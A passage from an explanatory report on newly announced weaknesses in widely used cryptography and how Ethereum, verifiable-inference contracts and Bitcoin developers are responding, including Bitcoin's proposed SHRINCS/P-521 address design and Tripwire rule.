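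Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the news the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

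Whitehouse also said that it and a paper Anthropic had published that Monday were "not in the same ballpark". The paper described a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards meant to replace today's encryption.

In the joint statement of December 5, mentioned at the start of this report, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their researchers had separately discovered the weaknesses. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A software update that fixes a bug would therefore not be enough, and users of an affected algorithm have to replace it.

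The companies are moving their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research, so secrecy will help only for a limited time.

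None of these statements shows whether the discoveries affect any ledger.

### What Ethereum's warning means for proofs

On December 6, two researchers, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, published a warning on the Ethereum Foundation's blog about BN254, an elliptic curve that many short proofs rely on. *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) reports that they said people should treat the curve as insecure even against attackers with ordinary computers. They did not estimate how much protection the curve still gives or when an attack might come.

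The Foundation said that Ethereum's base layer is not at risk and that people with money in ordinary wallets don't need to do anything. It told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides who paid whom, to withdraw their money calmly in the coming weeks. It also asked developers of rollups, bridges and other applications that use BN254 proofs to review their security.

The warning matters a good deal for verifiable inference. The small Groth16 proofs that let an Ethereum contract check a model's output normally use the BN254 curve, because Ethereum has built-in operations for it. The low price of checking these proofs depends on those operations.

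Groth16's trusted setup publishes values derived from its secrets, and the secrets stay hidden only because a problem on the elliptic curve is hard to solve. Anyone who solved it could recover the secrets and forge a proof that the lender's model had approved any application they chose, even if every participant in the setup had destroyed their share.

Developers can switch to another curve or check larger proofs that use only hash functions, though the second option takes more gas. Either way, someone must be able to change the contract's checking code. If nobody can, the contract will keep accepting BN254 proofs, including forged ones, for as long as Ethereum runs. Its users would have to leave, as the Foundation has advised Tornado Cash users to do.

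In the longer term, Ethereum's accounts and validators also need signatures that can withstand quantum computers. The Foundation hopes to finish that work by the end of 2027, but Daodu describes the date as a goal, not a deadline. Solana and Zcash are also speeding up their plans, according to *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* (Stone, 2026).

### Bitcoin's planned replacement

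Within a day of the US announcement, nine Bitcoin developers made post-quantum signatures their top priority and promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027 (*Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, 2026). They knew of no concrete attack and had no private information.

Several of them published an outline on December 7. In *Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade* (2026), they write that confidence in the mathematical problem behind Bitcoin's current signatures "seems to be eroding". This is their judgment, and it does not show which algorithms the AI companies studied.

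The design adds a new type of address with two ways to spend the money in it. One uses SHRINCS, a hash-based signature scheme that the developers want as a permanent foundation. The other uses P-521, an elliptic curve that works with much larger numbers than Bitcoin's current curve. P-521 signatures are small and familiar to wallet makers, but the developers do not assume that the curve will stay safe forever.

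Every wallet would therefore have to include the SHRINCS option, even if its owner never expected to use it. If P-521 became unsafe, the network could disable it and nobody would lose access to their money. Wallets could also require both kinds of signature to guard against mistakes in new SHRINCS software.

A proposed rule called Tripwire would automatically disable the P-521 elliptic curve once someone proved on the ledger that they could break it. A thief would keep quiet and steal instead, so the rule works only if an honest researcher breaks the curve first. The rule is meant to make clear in advance that the network expects to disable the curve one day, which gives wallet makers a strong reason to include a safer alternative. The developers say it is not a security mechanism.

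The change protects only people who move their money to the new addresses, and it can't take effect without the support of Bitcoin's users. The developers take no position on coins left at old addresses. If thieves became able to forge the old signatures, Bitcoin's users would have to choose between freezing those coins, which would lock out every owner who had not moved them in time, and letting the thieves spend them.
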